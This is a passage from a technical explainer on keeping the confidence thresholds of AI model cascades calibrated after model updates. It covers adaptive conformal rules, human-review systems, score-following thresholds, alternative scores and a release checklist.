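Without labels, the operator can still choose a cut-off that keeps the old acceptance rate, as in the earlier scale-shift example. This fully repairs the threshold after a pure scale shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves the general point for prediction sets. If a strictly increasing function φ transforms every score, the scores keep their order and ties, so a rule that picks the k-th score picks the same example. The cut-off moves from q to φ(q), and every decision stays the same. In the sharpened example, the cut-off moves from 0.80 to 0.889.

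If the ranking or the accuracy has changed, matching the old acceptance rate preserves only the cost. In the earlier case where right and wrong answers swapped scores across the threshold, matching leaves the threshold where it was, because the acceptance rate never changed. Matching also wastes money after an improvement. If the new version could safely answer 85% of queries, the system would still escalate 30% instead of 15%.

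Some systems build the matching into the score. In *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), each retrained forecasting model outputs a percentile instead of a raw score. A value of 0.90 means the raw score is at least as high as 90% of the scores the same model gave in its latest validation period. A threshold of 0.30 on this scale would escalate about 30% of similar queries after every retraining.

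The sample used to set the threshold must resemble live traffic. *Seeing the Options* (2026) tested a label-free threshold of this kind on models that choose among visual candidates or abstain when none is right. The threshold reduced the spread in abstention rates by 61% to 65%. But on websites with fewer unanswerable requests and harder answerable ones, the models abstained on 9.1% of answerable requests instead of the intended 5%. Setting the threshold with requests from those websites lowered the rate to 6.5%.

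Unlabelled queries are easy to collect, so sample size is seldom a problem. About 930 queries are enough to estimate a 70% acceptance rate to within three percentage points. Rare events require far larger samples. By Berlin's rule, estimating a 0.1% false alarm rate to within a quarter of its value takes 64,000 harmless inputs.

### Thresholds that follow errors

An online rule adjusts the threshold after every labelled answer. The best-known one is adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021 for prediction sets. It adjusts the error level αₜ used to choose the cut-off:

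αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ, so the next set includes more answers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, applies the same idea directly to the threshold:

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + η(eₜ − α)

In a cascade, eₜ would be 1 when the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, including when it escalates. If α is 3.5%, matching the 35 wrong answers the example system accepted per 1,000 queries, and η is 0.01, each accepted error raises the threshold by 0.00965 and every other query lowers it by 0.00035. These movements cancel at 35 errors per 1,000 queries. The sharpened scores raise the count to 59, so the threshold starts rising at about 0.24 per 1,000 queries. It would cover most of the distance from 0.80 to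 0.889 within about 1,000 queries, slowing as the errors decrease.

The rule works however the scores change, and a short calculation shows why. Adding up all the updates gives

τ_end − τ_start = η × (accepted errors − α × queries)

When the threshold is above 1, the system accepts nothing, so it makes no accepted errors and lowers the threshold again. The threshold can therefore rise from 0.80 by at most about 0.21, which limits accepted errors to 0.21/0.01 = 21 more than the allowance of 3.5% of queries.

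This guarantee covers the whole period, not any particular week. If the threshold has drifted down during a stretch with few errors, a bad update can use up the saved error allowance all at once. The rule also requires immediate feedback on whether each accepted answer is right, and a system with that feedback would hardly need a confidence score. In practice, an operator would check a random share of the accepted answers and give each error found more weight, as in the selective auditing method described earlier.

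### Careful Judge

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, aim for a guarantee at every step instead of on average. Their system, CARE, handles yes-or-no decisions like this:

1. The AI model gives an answer and a confidence.
2. A second model, trained on past differences between the AI and human reviewers, corrects both.
3. The system accepts the corrected answer if its confidence is above the threshold, unless it has selected the query for extra review.
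4. Otherwise, a person decides. The system uses that decision to improve the correction and, at regular checkpoints, to recalibrate the threshold.

The threshold depends on how confident the corrected model is when it answers past queries incorrectly. People review an unrepresentative sample of queries, so the calculation weights each one according to how likely the system was to select it for review.

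The final decision is guaranteed to be wrong with probability at most ε, whatever the correction model has learned. This guarantee counts human decisions as correct, so the error rate among accepted answers can exceed ε. On videos of workplace hazards, with ε = 5%, the system sent 21.7% of queries to people, while a fixed calibrated threshold sent 57.1%. If people decide those 21.7% without error, a 5% overall limit would allow up to 6.4% of the accepted answers to be wrong.

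The method assumes that queries keep coming from the same distribution and that reviewers are always right. Zhang and colleagues tested it with eight models on hate-speech detection. It reduced human reviews for all of them, but no model changed partway through a run. After replacing the model, an operator would presumably have to run the new one on the stored human-reviewed queries and recalibrate before relying on the guarantee.

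### Thresholds that follow scores

Some adaptive thresholds respond to recent scores, not to errors. Pradheep, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrugalSOT*, built a cascade for the Raspberry Pi 5, a very small computer. A separate model scores the relevance of each answer, and the system escalates if the score R is too low. The threshold T is a moving average of the scores:

T_new = 0.2 · R + 0.8 · T_old

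If an update raises every score by 0.10, the threshold rises by 0.089 within ten queries. This is useful after a scale shift, but the threshold also falls when worse answers lower the scores.

| Change | Rule that follows errors | Rule that follows scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise, answers stay the same | Raises the threshold as extra errors appear | Raises the threshold almost at once |
| Answers get worse and scores fall | Changes little, so the system escalates more | Lowers the threshold and accepts about as many as before |
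| Answers get worse, scores stay the same | Raises the threshold | Does nothing |

In the second row, the fall in scores was a correct warning, but the moving average lowers the threshold to match. An operator watching the acceptance rate would also miss the problem, because the rule keeps that rate steady. Pradheep and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 because weights above 0.5 made the threshold oscillate and weights below 0.1 made it adapt too slowly. They don't report a test in which answer quality fell.

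### When no threshold works

Sometimes no threshold works well. The *VX-One* study tested a classifier that labels network traffic as normal or as one of several kinds of attack, and abstains if its highest probability is below a threshold. Its scores saturate in the same way as a language model's. The study removed one kind of attack at a time from the training data, then measured how often the classifier abstained on that kind at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.99.

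On the first of two datasets, the threshold worked as intended. The classifier abstained on 37.5% of unfamiliar attacks at a threshold of 0.50 and on 97.3% at 0.99. On the second dataset, it abstained on only 17.8% at 0.99. For five of the seven kinds of attack, the median top probability was at least 0.999, and nearly all the wrong labels were "normal". The gap between the top two probabilities was no more useful, because it had saturated too.

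Retraining with labelled examples of the missing attacks raised abstention at a threshold of 0.50 to 87.9% on the first dataset. On the second, abstention stayed at zero, but the average AUROC of a separate output that only distinguishes attacks from normal traffic rose from 0.783 to 0.969. When a score has saturated, the operator has to change the model or use a different score.

### Replacing the score

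An alternative score is agreement, the share of matching answers when the system asks the model the same question several times. Agreement doesn't require log-probabilities, so it still works when a vendor withdraws them or changes how it reports them. Format tokens and small differences in wording also affect the score less, because the system compares only the final answers.

However, agreement between samples still shifts when the model's probabilities change. If the model gives an option a probability of 0.80, that option appears in about 80% of samples drawn at temperature 1. If an update raises the probability to 0.889, it appears in about 89%. The agreement score shifts by as much as the probability did, plus sampling noise, which has a standard error of 0.13 for ten samples at a probability of 0.80.

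Measuring agreement is also expensive. At the Claude prices used earlier, sampling the small model four times per query and escalating 30% of queries costs $9.41 per thousand queries, compared with $9.49 for the large model alone. With five samples, the cost rises to $11.05. Sharing the cost of the prompt between samples would help, but with many samples the saving disappears. Zellinger and Thomson rejected resampling for this reason. When they wrote, Llama 3.1 405B typically cost 15 times as much as the 8B version, so about 15 samples from the small model cost as much as one answer from the large one.

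The other alternative is a separate checker, a second model that scores the first model's answers. If the operator updates the main model but not the checker, an identical answer keeps its score. This removes one cause of scale shifts, but the error rate among accepted answers still depends on the main model's accuracy. Suppose a checker passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the main model is right 80% of the time, 5.3% of the accepted answers are wrong. If its accuracy falls to 70%, that rises to 8.7% with the same checker and threshold.

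A new main model may also write answers unlike those the checker was trained on. Nandakishore asked the workflow model to verify 120 claims against short documents, a task it hadn't been trained on. It was right 61.7% of the time, versus 85.8% on yes-or-no questions from its own benchmark, and it accepted a third of the unsupported claims. No threshold brought the accepted error rate down to 10%. The test was small and exploratory, but it is a good reason to retest the checker after every change to the main model.

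Agreement scores should therefore shift less than log-probabilities when prompts or reporting formats change, and a fixed checker's scores should also stay stable under some changes to the main model. The threshold still needs refitting with either method. An operator can compare all three scores by computing them for the old and new versions on the same labelled set and checking which old thresholds still meet their targets.

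### A release routine

1. **Record what the threshold depends on.** Store it with the model version, precision, prompt template, decoding settings, serving software and formula for the score, along with the acceptance and error rates measured when it was set. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a paper on protecting exercises from AI cheating, repeats its calibration whenever the model version, prompt, decoding policy, tokenizer or system configuration changes. The same rule works for a threshold. If any stored item changes, someone has to recheck the number.

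2. **Pin every version that allows it.** This includes the serving software and any checker, as well as the model. Begin replacing a pinned model well before the vendor shuts it down, while both versions are still available.

3. **Run the old and new versions side by side.** Use shadow scoring, covered earlier, before the new version's decisions take effect. If the vendor has already replaced the model without notice, compare the new scores with stored ones.

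4. **Refit for each task.** Choose the new cut-off on one part of the labelled set, with a margin below the error target, and test it once on another part. *Fighting Fire with Fire* also keeps its final calibration calls separate from those used in development, so that lucky results don't influence the choice. If there are no labels yet, match the old acceptance rate to control the cost, and start checking a sample of accepted answers.

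5. **Switch in stages.** Send perhaps 10% of queries to the new version first. On a system with 1,000 queries a day, it takes about nine days to measure a 70% acceptance rate to within three points at that share. An error rate takes much longer, so a short trial can catch a large scale shift but not a small rise in errors.

6. **Keep a way back.** Store the model and threshold as one unit, so that nobody can restore one without the other. If the operator in the sharpened example went back to the old model but kept the new threshold of 0.889, the system would accept 55% of queries instead of 70%, and the cost would rise from $4.49 to $5.91 per thousand.
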